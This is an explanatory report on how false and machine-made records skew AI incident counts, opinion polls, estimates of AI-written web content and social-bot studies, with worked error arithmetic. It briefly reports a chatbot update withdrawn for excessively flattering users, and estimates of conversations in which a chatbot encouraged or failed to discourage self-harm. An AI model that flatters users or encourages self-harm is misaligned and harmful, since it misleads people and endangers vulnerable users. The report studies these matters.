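# How Synthetic Content Distorts the Data Used to Track AI Incidents, Public Opinion and Adoption

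## What is monitored, and how false records change the result

Officials, insurers, forecasters and AI companies want to know how widely people use artificial intelligence, what harm it does and what the public thinks of it. Official statistics are limited, so they rely on databases of news reports about AI accidents and misuse, opinion polls, social media posts, replies to public consultations, and counts of visits, downloads and users. Most of this material comes in over the open internet, and almost anyone can add to it. False records have never cost much to make, and language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language, have lowered the cost further.

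Some of the false records are synthetic content, meaning text, images, survey answers or accounts that software produces wholly or mainly and that somebody passes off as a person's. People make the rest. Who or what made the records makes little difference to the published figure, because the size of the error depends on how many false records there are and in which direction they skew the figure.

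### Who watches AI, and through which data

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. If the harm could plausibly have followed but did not, the event is an AI hazard. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.)

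Regulators have begun to demand incident reports from companies, but little of what they receive becomes public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires companies behind "high-risk" systems and the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but the reports go to different authorities and nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only extreme events at a handful of leading developers. Outsiders therefore count news stories. The OECD's monitor, whose stated aim is to give policymakers evidence, uses software to sort press articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD does not verify the articles. The separate AI Incident Database crowd-sources media reports.

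To price a policy, insurers need to know how often a loss occurs and how large it tends to be, and for AI they have neither figure. US state commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Tech-tonic shifts* (2024), from the research arm of the reinsurer Swiss Re, used 13,398 incidents from the OECD's monitor as a stand-in for the frequency of AI losses, added historic loss data for severity and ranked ten industries by risk. IT services came top, with about 55% of the total on the frequency side. The broker WTW cited a rise in incidents of roughly 50% a year between 2022 and 2024 when it warned clients about their exposure, according to a summary of its report in Risk & Insurance's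 *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026).

Governments track public opinion through polls. The British government, for example, has commissioned a repeated survey of attitudes to data and AI since 2021. Companies also watch social media, where changes in opinion appear sooner. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT within days of releasing it, after users posted many examples of the model flattering them excessively.

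Forecasters and investors read usage counts as evidence of adoption and demand. Safety researchers need them too, because a raw tally of incidents mixes up how often AI does harm per use, how many people use it and how readily journalists write about it. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these for conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They started from ChatGPT's weekly users (140 million in January 2024, about 850 million in December 2025), the split of web traffic among the main AI sites, and OpenAI's statement that around 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From these they estimated that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the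 2025 ones. Total harm therefore rose, while harm per conversation fell by almost half. An inflated user count would have little effect on the rate per conversation, because the same count is used to estimate both the conversations and the bad responses, so it mostly cancels out. The totals and the threefold growth in conversations depend on the count directly.

### The kinds of false record

Search-engine filler is made up of mass-produced web pages meant to attract search traffic and sell advertising. Spam is a cruder version found in comment fields, inboxes and product listings. The people who make filler and spam are rarely thinking about AI monitoring, but they distort it because programs that gather news or web text can collect filler along with everything else, and every extra page adds to a count of pages.

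Machine-written commentary is meant to pass for people's opinions. It includes reviews, posts and consultation replies that carry a person's name, though no such person wrote them or holds the view. With a language model, one operator can produce thousands of differently worded comments, so the old method of searching for identical text fails to detect them.

An inauthentic account is a social media account that hides who runs it or pretends to be someone else. An organised network of these accounts may use software, paid staff who post manually, or both. A social bot is any account that software runs wholly or partly. Some social bots are not deceptive, such as those that openly post earthquake alerts.

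A synthetic respondent is a program that answers a survey while posing as a person. Pollsters also knowingly ask language models what people would think, a practice that Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, treats separately. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) criticises this open use, warning that substituting generated answers for human ones could, at the extreme, cut opinion research off from the people it claims to describe. The polling firm SSRS also distinguishes bots from real people who answer at random to collect the reward or who aren't paying attention. The usual term "bogus respondents" covers both groups.

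Some people also fake AI behaviour, for example by inventing a screenshot in which a chatbot threatens its user or by writing a post on a site reserved for AI agents. These fakes are then counted as evidence of what AI systems do. Text detectors, which estimate from wording alone whether a language model wrote a text, are designed for the opposite problem, machine text presented as human work.

AI-assisted text, which a real person drafts or edits with a language model, can still express that person's view. Someone who has a chatbot tidy up a complaint or translate a reply to a consultation should be included in a count of people who hold that view. The problem arises when the content of the answer matters and the person did not supply it. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) describes participants who appear to have had a language model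 write their answers, so that real people submitted accounts of experiences that may never have happened. Such a survey is sound as a head count but not as evidence about working life. Wording alone cannot show whether a respondent had a model invent the answer or only polish it. The study's detector caught most of the falsified texts but missed several that participants had lightly revised, and even a flawless detector of AI-written text would flag honest respondents who only wanted help with grammar.

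### Opt-in panels and probability samples

Researchers have studied false records in surveys for years, and much of the problem comes from how pollsters recruit respondents. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for pay, after seeing a banner ad, a social media post or an email. For a probability sample, the pollster draws names or addresses at random from a list that covers the population, so nobody can volunteer. Pew recruits its panel by post from a random selection of residential addresses, and the members also answer online. The false records therefore come from self-selection rather than the online format.

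Members of an opt-in panel can take as many surveys as they like and earn a little for each, so they have an incentive to finish quickly. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) examined the answers of 11,114 opt-in respondents whom Pew surveyed in November 2024 to four questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, 8% that they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, only two of which were completed, 9% that they had received payments in 2023 from a federal agency that ceased to exist in 1920, and 6% that they used a social network Pew had made up. Altogether, 18% said yes to at least one question.

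Only about 1% of the written answers looked machine-made, though Mercer notes that subtler ones may have gone undetected. The false records in that sample therefore appeared to come mostly from people in a hurry. The fieldwork is two years old, and programs that can convincingly fill in a whole survey have since become easier to build.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a dataset has *n* records and a share *c* of them is false. This *c* is the contamination share: the fraction of records that do not come from the source the dataset should represent. Let *p* be the true value, say the proportion of the public that worries about AI, and let *r* be the average among the false records. On average the genuine records contribute (1 − *c*)*np* "worried" answers and the false ones contribute *cnr*. Adding these and dividing by *n* gives

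expected estimate = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cr*

and subtracting the true value *p* leaves

error = *c*(*r* − *p*).

This error does not depend on the number of records, so collecting more of them does not reduce it. For a yes/no question, the error can never exceed *c*. If the false records have the same average as the genuine ones, the error is zero, however many false records there are. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) derives an error of the same form for researchers who deliberately mix generated answers into an unbiased sample. A generated estimate with bias *b* and weight *w* adds a bias of *wb*. Those researchers choose *w*, but nobody chooses *c*, and it is often unknown.

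If exactly half the public is concerned about AI and 5% of a poll's records are false, all of them "concerned", the expected result is 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 100 = 52.5%. Five percent is realistic. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) estimated the bogus share in opt-in polls at 4 to 7%, according to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*. It also found that bogus answers could shift presidential approval ratings by several points.

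With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error (the range that chance alone would explain in 19 samples out of 20) is about 3 points either way, so a careful reader of the 52.5% result would still regard 50% as possible. With 100,000 respondents, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points, but the 2.5-point error remains. The pollster now reports a range of 52.2% to 52.8%, which excludes the true figure of 50%. Judged by its typical error, this poll is about as good as a clean random sample of 400 people. The same problem affects any claim about opinion that rests on millions of posts.

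False records distort estimates of rare events proportionally more. Suppose 1% of people have experienced some harm from AI, 3% of the records are false, and half of the false records report the harm, as random yes-or-no answers would. The estimate is then 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 50, or nearly 2.5%. The error of about 1.5 points is smaller than in the poll on concern, but it makes the harm look about two and a half times as common as it is. About three in five of the reports of harm are false.

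Trap questions use the same algebra to infer how many records are false. Almost nobody has visited the space station, so *p* is practically zero and the estimate equals *cr*. Since *r* cannot exceed 1, a result of 10% means that at least 10% of the records in Mercer's sample were false, ignoring accidental answers.

Bogus respondents appear to have inflated an estimate of Holocaust denial among young Americans. In an opt-in survey in December 2023, 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth", and the figure made headlines. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reports that only 3% of under-30s agreed when Pew put the question, in the same words, to its randomly recruited panel. If false records alone explain the gap, they made up about 17.5% of the young group if all of them agreed, and about 36% if half did. Such large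 shares are more plausible because bogus respondents often claim to be young, possibly to qualify for more surveys. In an earlier Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the genuine members of an opt-in panel are not a random sample of young people either.

The formula assumes that the genuine records are right on average. When they aren't, their error and the error from bogus records can offset each other. Mercer's survey took place just after the 2024 presidential election. Before any screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were level at 48% each, close to the real result (Trump won about 50%). Removing everyone who failed a trap question put Harris 3 points ahead, and two other screening methods put her 6 and 7 points ahead. Her supporters were over-represented among the genuine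 respondents, and the bogus respondents had hidden this by disproportionately claiming to have voted for Trump. In an earlier study of the 2020 election, suspect respondents claimed by wide margins to have voted for Joe Biden. Mercer thinks it plausible that many of them just name the winner. If so, cleaning a dataset can make its headline figure worse, and the value of *r* in one survey is a poor guide to the next.

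A changing share of false records can also produce a trend where none exists. If concern stays at 40% for several years, but false records are always "concerned" and their share grows from 2% to 10%, the published figure climbs from 41.2% to 46%. A constant share distorts a trend much less. If 5% of records are false throughout and *r* stays the same, a true rise of 10 points shows up as 9.5. This arithmetic underlies Mengesha and colleagues' argument that stable biases cancel when analysts compare two periods. But language models have spread so fast that a steady share of machine-made records, which the argument requires, is not a safe assumption.

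If a share *c* of the entries in an incident count is false, the count is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*). According to TIME, reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, or 2.25-fold over the two years. If the 2022 total contained no false entries, 56% of the 2024 total would have to be false to explain the whole rise, which is hard to believe of a database with human editors. Changes in press attention are a likelier distortion. TIME attributes part of the rise to increased media coverage, and the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The top of Swiss Re's ranking is also fairly robust to false entries. If a tenth of its incidents had been false and all of those had concerned IT services, the industry's true share would still be 50%.

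Such calculations need values for *c*, *r* and *p*, which are not readily available for most ways of monitoring AI. Three questions help to find them, or to establish that nobody can. The first is how records get into the data and who gains by adding false ones. The second is who measured the contamination and how. For example, a trap question misses careful fakes, and an analyst has to correct a text detector's count for the detector's own mistakes. The third is whether there is an independent source that the same false records could not have entered, as Pew's postal recruits were for the Holocaust question.

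## How much of the new web is written by AI

The number of machine-written pages in data gathered from the open web depends first on how common such pages are. Several groups' headline estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to about 50%, mostly because the groups counted different things. All of the estimates include AI-assisted text, so they would overstate the amount of synthetic content even with a perfect detector.

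### Four counts

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 copies made between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 pages in all. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a downloadable detector that scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and counted pages that scored at least 0.2. In July 2026, 10% of pages met that cutoff.

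Most of the flagged pages were commercial. In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The tenfold gap between .com and .gov is approximate because the .gov sample had only 669 pages, of which the detector flagged about five.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that by mid-2025, Pangram's commercial detector labelled about 35% of the web pages they sampled AI-generated or AI-assisted. They took 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025 from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. They used the oldest stored copy of each page to approximate what was new that month. They kept only the longest paragraph from each page and dropped pages where it had fewer than 100 words.

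The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that helps clients rank in search results. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) classified 55,400 dated English-language articles and "listicles" from Common Crawl with three commercial detectors and averaged the results. The share of new articles that were primarily AI-generated reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, 49.6% in early 2025 and 49.9% in early 2026. The study replaces Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (October 2025), whose title the new figures no longer support. The earlier study relied on a single detector and produced figures about 3 points higher.

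The newest and largest count is by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of all pages and 33% of English pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

| Study | Pages | Detector | What counts | Result |
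|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of every kind and age | Open Pangram | Score of 0.2 or more | 10% in July 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages with a paragraph of 100 words or more | Pangram v3 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | New English articles of 100 words or more | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, averaged | Mostly AI text (for GPTZero, an "AI" or "mixed" label) | 49.9% in early 2026 |
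| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for error | Any AI-generated or AI-edited text | 24% in August 2026 |

### Stock, flow and kinds of page

The 10% figure covers everything that was online and open to the crawler in July 2026. A page from 2015 that is still up can appear in every sample, even though it predates ChatGPT. Dolezal's team and Graphite measured only the pages that were new in a given month or quarter. Bestvater and colleagues approximated this by keeping only pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch, and the detector flagged 35% of those.

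That matches the Internet Archive result, but the match is uncertain. Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that they are not a random subset of the web. In a sample of 10,000, that leaves at most 1,500 pages, so the margin of error from chance alone is at least 2.4 points either way. The 35% also averages all dated pages published since late 2022, including those from 2023, when machine text was rarer, so the share is presumably higher among the newest ones.

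Graphite's figure is higher still because it covers only articles. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026) notes that the Pew sample also included forums, home pages and category pages, where people have less use for a text generator. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) notes that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl's crawler. Their articles are presumably written by people, so leaving them out raises the measured AI share in every study that uses the archive.

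Graphite's plateau is harder to reconcile with the finding by Visokay and colleagues that growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. Even if the machine-written share of new pages stays constant, the share across the whole web rises, because each year's new pages contain more machine text than the old ones. But if half of new pages were always machine-written and the web grew at a steady pace, the yearly rise would shrink as the overall share approached 50%.

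If both results are right, something else must have grown as well. One possibility is the number of pages that AI-written sites publish. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites instead of pages, and compared how many new pages the Internet Archive had captured from each before and after ChatGPT's launch. Sites that are now mostly machine-written had a median of 2.3 times as many new pages after the launch, compared with 0.7 times as many for other sites. Product and business pages, which Graphite leaves out, may also be catching up with articles. The plateau could also be due to detectors missing more AI text than they used to.

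### How a text detector works and how to test one

Pangram's detectors are themselves language models. The developers take a general model and train it on texts known to be written by people, written by people and edited by machine, or written entirely by machine, until it sorts them correctly. The model learns statistical habits of word choice and sentence structure, a few of which readers can see for themselves. On the recent pages that Bestvater and colleagues examined, for example, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. The commercial version splits a long text into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into a verdict.

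Binoculars, the main free alternative, uses a pair of language models to measure how predictable a text is, without training on labelled examples, and classifies unusually predictable text as machine-made. Passages that the models have memorised also look predictable, so it can misclassify human writing. When He and Govindan ran Binoculars on sites from 2014, its false positives included a site that hosts the Bible.

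A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, and its true-positive rate is the share of machine texts it catches. The false-positive rate is fairly easy to measure, since people wrote nearly everything on the web before ChatGPT launched. Graphite ran its three detectors on 15,700 articles from before the launch and got false-positive rates of 1.4 to 1.8%. The true-positive rate is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of real web pages known to be machine-made, so researchers have to generate their own texts. Graphite had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed fewer than 2% on average. Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had edited.

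Less friendly tests give worse results. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 72% of fully machine-written English text on a public benchmark, and only 36% of machine text in other languages. On English pages from before 2022 it wrongly flagged 4.5%. On pages that mixed English with another language it flagged 28.5%, apparently because site templates set it off. Pangram's paid detector did far better. It flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. (Pangram gave the team free credits, and gave Dolezal's team a grant. Both say it had no influence on the work.)

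High agreement rates between detectors can also be misleading. Open Pangram and the company's paid version 3.3 agreed on 96% of the 62,370 pages that Pew Research Center ran through both. Since both call the great majority of pages human, they would agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Rival products seem to disagree with each other's AI labels more often than with each other's human labels. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that, in a comparison on 1,000 newspaper articles, GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 108 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled AI, but on only 10 of the 500 that it had labelled human.

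Detectors can also become outdated. He and Govindan built their method around Binoculars in mid-2025, when it recognised nearly all the test sites they had made with Wix, a commercial website builder. After Wix overhauled its product, they made 67 new sites in September 2026, and the method recognised none. It also missed every site they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3. Pangram's paid detector identified all the new Wix sites and correctly classified all 1,320 individual pages in another test, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Because their method misses some machine-written sites, they present their result as a lower bound: 20.9% of sites archived in the first seven months of 2026 were mostly machine-written. Their estimates dip after the first half of 2025, and they suspect that newer models are the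 reason.

Short texts contain too few words for the habits to show. In tests by Dolezal and colleagues, Binoculars caught 62% of machine texts of one to ten words and wrongly flagged 35% of human ones. For texts of 11 to 50 words, it caught 97% and wrongly flagged 18%. The better detectors were nearly perfect above 50 words. The web studies therefore exclude or cannot judge short passages, so their results do not carry over to social media posts, product reviews or the briefer replies to public consultations.

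Edited text is hard to classify partly because no fixed point separates a polished human text from a machine text with human touches. Visokay and colleagues tested the detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model, which had typically supplied about three quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars 34%, but the Pangram detectors also flagged a quarter or more of the documents in which the model had written less than a quarter of the words. Some detectors offer a "mixed" label, and users must decide whether to count it as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for the plain "AI" label on college admissions essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts.

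### Correcting the flagged share

The share of pages that a detector flags is not the share that machines wrote, but the two error rates link them. Let *s* be the true share of machine-written pages, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of all pages, a fraction *st* is machine-written and flagged, and a fraction (1 − *s*)*f* is human and wrongly flagged. The flagged share *q* is the sum:

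*q* = *st* + (1 − *s*)*f*

Collecting the terms in *s* gives *q* − *f* = *s*(*t* − *f*), and therefore

*s* = (*q* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

Statisticians know this as the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it for medical screening tests, which have the same two kinds of error.

For the Pew study, *q* is 10%. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which Pew Research Center regards as mostly mistakes. That makes 1% a fair value for *f*, because it comes from the same kind of page, detector and cut-off. The value of *t* is less certain. If the detector catches 90% of machine pages, the true share is 0.09/0.89, or about 10%, because the pages it misses and the pages it wrongly flags roughly cancel out. If it catches 70%, close to the benchmark result for English, the true share is 0.09/0.69, or about 13%. Among dated pages since ChatGPT, the same two assumptions turn 35% into 38%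 or 49%, and the higher figure is almost exactly Graphite's number.

Correcting for Graphite's own error rates barely changes its estimate, from 49.9% to 49.6%. The plateau it reports depends on the detectors catching a constant share of machine-written articles over time. If they had caught 99% in early 2025 and only 85% a year later, a measured share that stayed at 50% would mean the true share had risen to about 58%. Graphite's tests on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 make such a steep decline in detection unlikely for unedited text up to March 2026.

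The formula breaks down when *t* is close to *f*, because the detector then flags human and machine pages about equally often and its output provides almost no information about the share. Visokay and colleagues' model estimates that the two rates are nearly equal for Binoculars on real web pages. In practice, their estimate of the share relies on Open Pangram, with separate false-positive rates for different languages, text lengths and types of site.

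The Pew team and Visokay's team applied the same detector to the same archive a month apart, but the Pew team arrived at 10% of English pages and Visokay's team at 33%. Detector error explains little of the gap, because correcting for a true-positive rate of 72% raises the Pew figure only to about 13%. Visokay's team also dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which is roughly four in ten. If every machine-written page were among those that remained, 13% would become 22%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the cut-off score and in the text each group gave the detector, since the Pew team used the whole body of the page, which can include menus and footers. The evidence for mid-2026 therefore supports only a broad range, with between a tenth and a third of English-language pages containing machine-written or machine-edited text.

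### The mood of machine text

The error in the earlier formula, *c*(*r* − *p*), depends on both the share of machine text and how that text differs from human text. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about the differences. They first asked 853 Americans, recruited through the opt-in panel Prolific, whether they agreed with each belief. Then they chose a measurable signal for each one and checked whether it moved with the AI share across the monthly samples. In the table below, the *p*-value in brackets is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real link.

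| Belief | Agreed | Signal | Correlation with AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | 61% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 (*p* = 0.004) |
| False information is more frequent | 75% | Share of checked claims that proved false | −0.19 (*p* = 0.27) |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | 72% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 (*p* = 0.0003) |
| Articles link less to outside sources | 70% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 (*p* = 0.48) |
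| Texts are longer and say less | 61% | How far the text can be compressed | −0.02 (*p* = 0.89) |
| Individual styles are disappearing | 83% | Overlap in short letter sequences | 0.24 (*p* = 0.17) |

The data supported only the first and third beliefs, and both results would pass a stricter threshold that accounts for six tests. The other four results are weaker evidence of no effect than they seem. To test the belief about false information, 50 people checked claims from five articles each, which covers at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight per month. The reported answers about that belief also add up to 110%, so at least one is a misprint. The AI share rose throughout the period, which weakens the two positive results because anything else that rose over the same months would correlate with it.

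The direct comparison of tone is more useful. Pages that the detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.7042, compared with 0.3400 for the other pages. The first score is 107% higher, as reported.

If an analyst tracked the mood of the web by averaging this score over new pages, the index would be 0.340 with no machine text. With a 35% share of machine text, it would be 0.65 × 0.340 + 0.35 × 0.704, or about 0.467, which is 37% higher even though human writing is no more cheerful. Because the share rose from almost nothing to 35% in under three years, the error would look like a trend. Even a 10% share would make the index 11% too high.

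The calculation assumes that the human pages would have been the same without the machine ones, and that the whole gap in tone is due to the machine. Neither assumption is quite true. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 80% of mostly machine-written sites and 60% of the others, and sales copy is cheerful whoever writes it. Where a chatbot replaced a copywriter, the tone may hardly have changed. The sentiment program's developers also tuned it on tweets, and it read only the first 500 characters of each page. The study did not single out pages about AI, for which the gap could be larger, smaller or reversed. The 37% is best taken as an illustration of how large the error can get.

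### What people read

Most new pages have few readers, and AI-written pages seem to have fewer than their share of new pages would suggest. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms, collected in June 2025. The detector it used classified 14% of the articles there, and 7% of those ranked first, as AI-generated. Correcting for the detector's false-positive rate of 4.2% and false-negative rate of 0.6% lowers these figures to about 10% and 3%. By Graphite's own count, about half of new articles at the time were AI-generated.

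On Microsoft's Bing, He and Govindan found a smaller penalty. They ran 10,000 how-to queries in 2025 and classed 13.6% of the sites in the results as mostly machine-written. Those sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the rest, and at least one appeared in the top ten for 44% of queries. The 13.6% is a minimum, for the reasons given above, but content farms target how-to questions in particular. The studies used different search engines and counted different things, so they do not settle whether search engines rank machine-written text lower. In both, such text made up a far smaller share of search results than of new articles.

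Chatbots that search the web cite AI-generated text at a similar rate. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. About 16% of the distinct sources the chatbots cited were AI-generated, according to Pangram.

Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many well-connected sites link to them, and also found more machine text on the less central ones. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia, Yahoo and Harvard, contained machine text, against 27.5% on the least central, which include hair salons, roofing firms and personal sites. The least central sites account for about four fifths of the growth in machine text since late 2021. A monitor that counts pages gives a roofing firm's blog post the same weight as a newspaper's front-page story,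 so it picks up machine text at the rate people publish it.

Counts of web pages also miss some of the most widely read AI-generated text. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for a month, and about six in ten visited a search page with an AI-generated summary. Search engines write these summaries when someone searches, so they don't appear in the archived pages or in estimates based on them.

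## Botometer and the search for automated accounts

Text detectors struggle with short posts, so researchers measuring how much of a social media debate comes from social bots usually judge whole accounts instead. For years their standard tool was Botometer, which scores accounts on Twitter (now X). A team at Indiana University launched it in May 2014 as BotOrNot. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) reported in *BotOrNot* that it had received more than a million requests in under two years. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), who are critics of the tool, wrote in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* that most scientific publications about social bots rely on it.

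### How the score works

When a user enters an account name, Botometer downloads up to 200 of the account's recent posts and up to 100 posts that mention it, and converts them into more than a thousand numbers called features. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) lists 1,150 of them in six groups. These describe the profile (such as the account's age or the number of digits in its name), the accounts it interacts with, the network of retweets and mentions around it, the gaps between its posts, its wording and its emotional tone.

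A random forest then turns the features into a score. The forest is a set of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions learned from labelled examples. If 70 of 100 trees vote "bot", the score is 0.7. This does not mean there is a 70% chance that the account is a bot, although many users read it that way, as the developers admit in Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), *Social Bots*.

The first labelled examples were about 15,000 bots that other researchers had caught with honeypots (decoy accounts that attract spammers) and 16,000 human accounts. On this collection, the model rated a random bot as more bot-like than a random human 95% of the time (this measure is called AUC, and guessing would score 50%). Varol's team and four volunteers then labelled a more recent set of 3,000 accounts, looking at each profile for about half a minute. The AUC on these accounts fell to 85%, but the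 labellers agreed with one another on only 75% of them, so the labels were uncertain.

The team then scored 14 million English-language accounts active in late 2015, using the score that best separated bots from humans in the labelled data as the cut-off. A model trained only on the honeypot accounts put the bot share at 9%, and one trained only on the newer accounts put it at up to 15%. Twitter's own figure in 2014 was 5 to 8.5% of its users. The much-quoted range of "9 to 15%" therefore comes from the difference between two sets of training data and does not account for the model's considerable errors. When results were weighted to match the 14 million accounts, the honeypot model agreed with the human labels 86% of the time, while a program that called every account human would be right 85% of the time if 15% of accounts were bots.

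### Where to draw the line

Suppose 10% of accounts are bots, and a given cut-off catches 80% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the humans. Among 1,000 accounts, it flags 80 of the 100 bots and 45 of the 900 humans. A study using this cut-off would report a bot share of 12.5%, close to the true 10%. But 45 of the 125 flagged accounts, or 36%, belong to people, so any findings about what "the bots" post would partly describe what people post. If only 2% of accounts were bots and the error rates stayed the same, the study would report a bot share of 6.5%, more than three times the true share, and about three quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

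A higher cut-off flags fewer people but misses more bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) measured both errors in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, scoring 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The humans included German members of parliament and members of the US Congress, and many of the bots were openly declared as bots. They then reweighted the data so that 15% of accounts were bots, and applied the cut-off of 0.76 that a study of the 2017 German election had used. Of the flagged accounts, 41% were human, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. A study with these error rates would report a bot share of about 5%, a third of the true share. When German politicians were the only humans in the sample, 76% of the flagged accounts were human.

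The scores also changed enough over the three months that 27% of the newly collected bots and 7% of the German politicians were above the cut-off on at least one day and below it on another. The developers objected that some of the politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had flagged and found that one automatically copied her Facebook posts to Twitter and most of the others had stopped tweeting.

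Botometer's third version tried to give users a real probability. It applies Bayes' rule:

P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

P(bot) is the share of bots among all accounts, and the developers set it at 15%, the top of their 2017 estimate. Suppose a certain score is four times as common among bots as among humans. If half of all accounts are bots, an account with that score has an 80% chance of being one. The chance falls to 41% if 15% of accounts are bots, and to 17% if 5% are. Gallwitz and Kreil call this circular, because a researcher has to assume the bot share in order to measure it. They argue that the same applies to cut-offs, since researchers who expect many bots will choose a low one.

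They go too far in concluding that such a tool is of hardly any use for estimating the share of automated accounts, because the correction used above for web pages needs no prior guess at that share. In the worked example it gives (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or exactly 10%. But it does need error rates measured on the same kind of accounts, which means checking a sample by hand, and few studies did that.

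### What hand checks found

Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the German election study in May 2019 with the same cut-off. The original had found that 9.9% of the parties' followers were social bots, while the repeat gave 51.8%, or 270,572 accounts. A new version of the tool may explain part of the jump, but Gallwitz and Kreil also noticed that Botometer gave very high scores to accounts that had tweeted only once or had become inactive. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts, spaced evenly through the list, and found no bots.

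They concluded that the best guess for the number of social bots among the followers was zero, but the sample does not quite support that. Even with no bots found in a sample of 109, the true share among the flagged accounts could still be almost 3%, or about 7,000 accounts. They also did not check the followers whom Botometer had rated human.

Only one team, which had studied tweets about vaccines, shared its list of flagged accounts with them. Of the 121 accounts they could examine, 116 showed no sign of automation. The owners included a pediatrician in California and a former World Health Organization director. At least two people were listed as "vaccine bots" because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog, and the appeal mentioned vaccinations.

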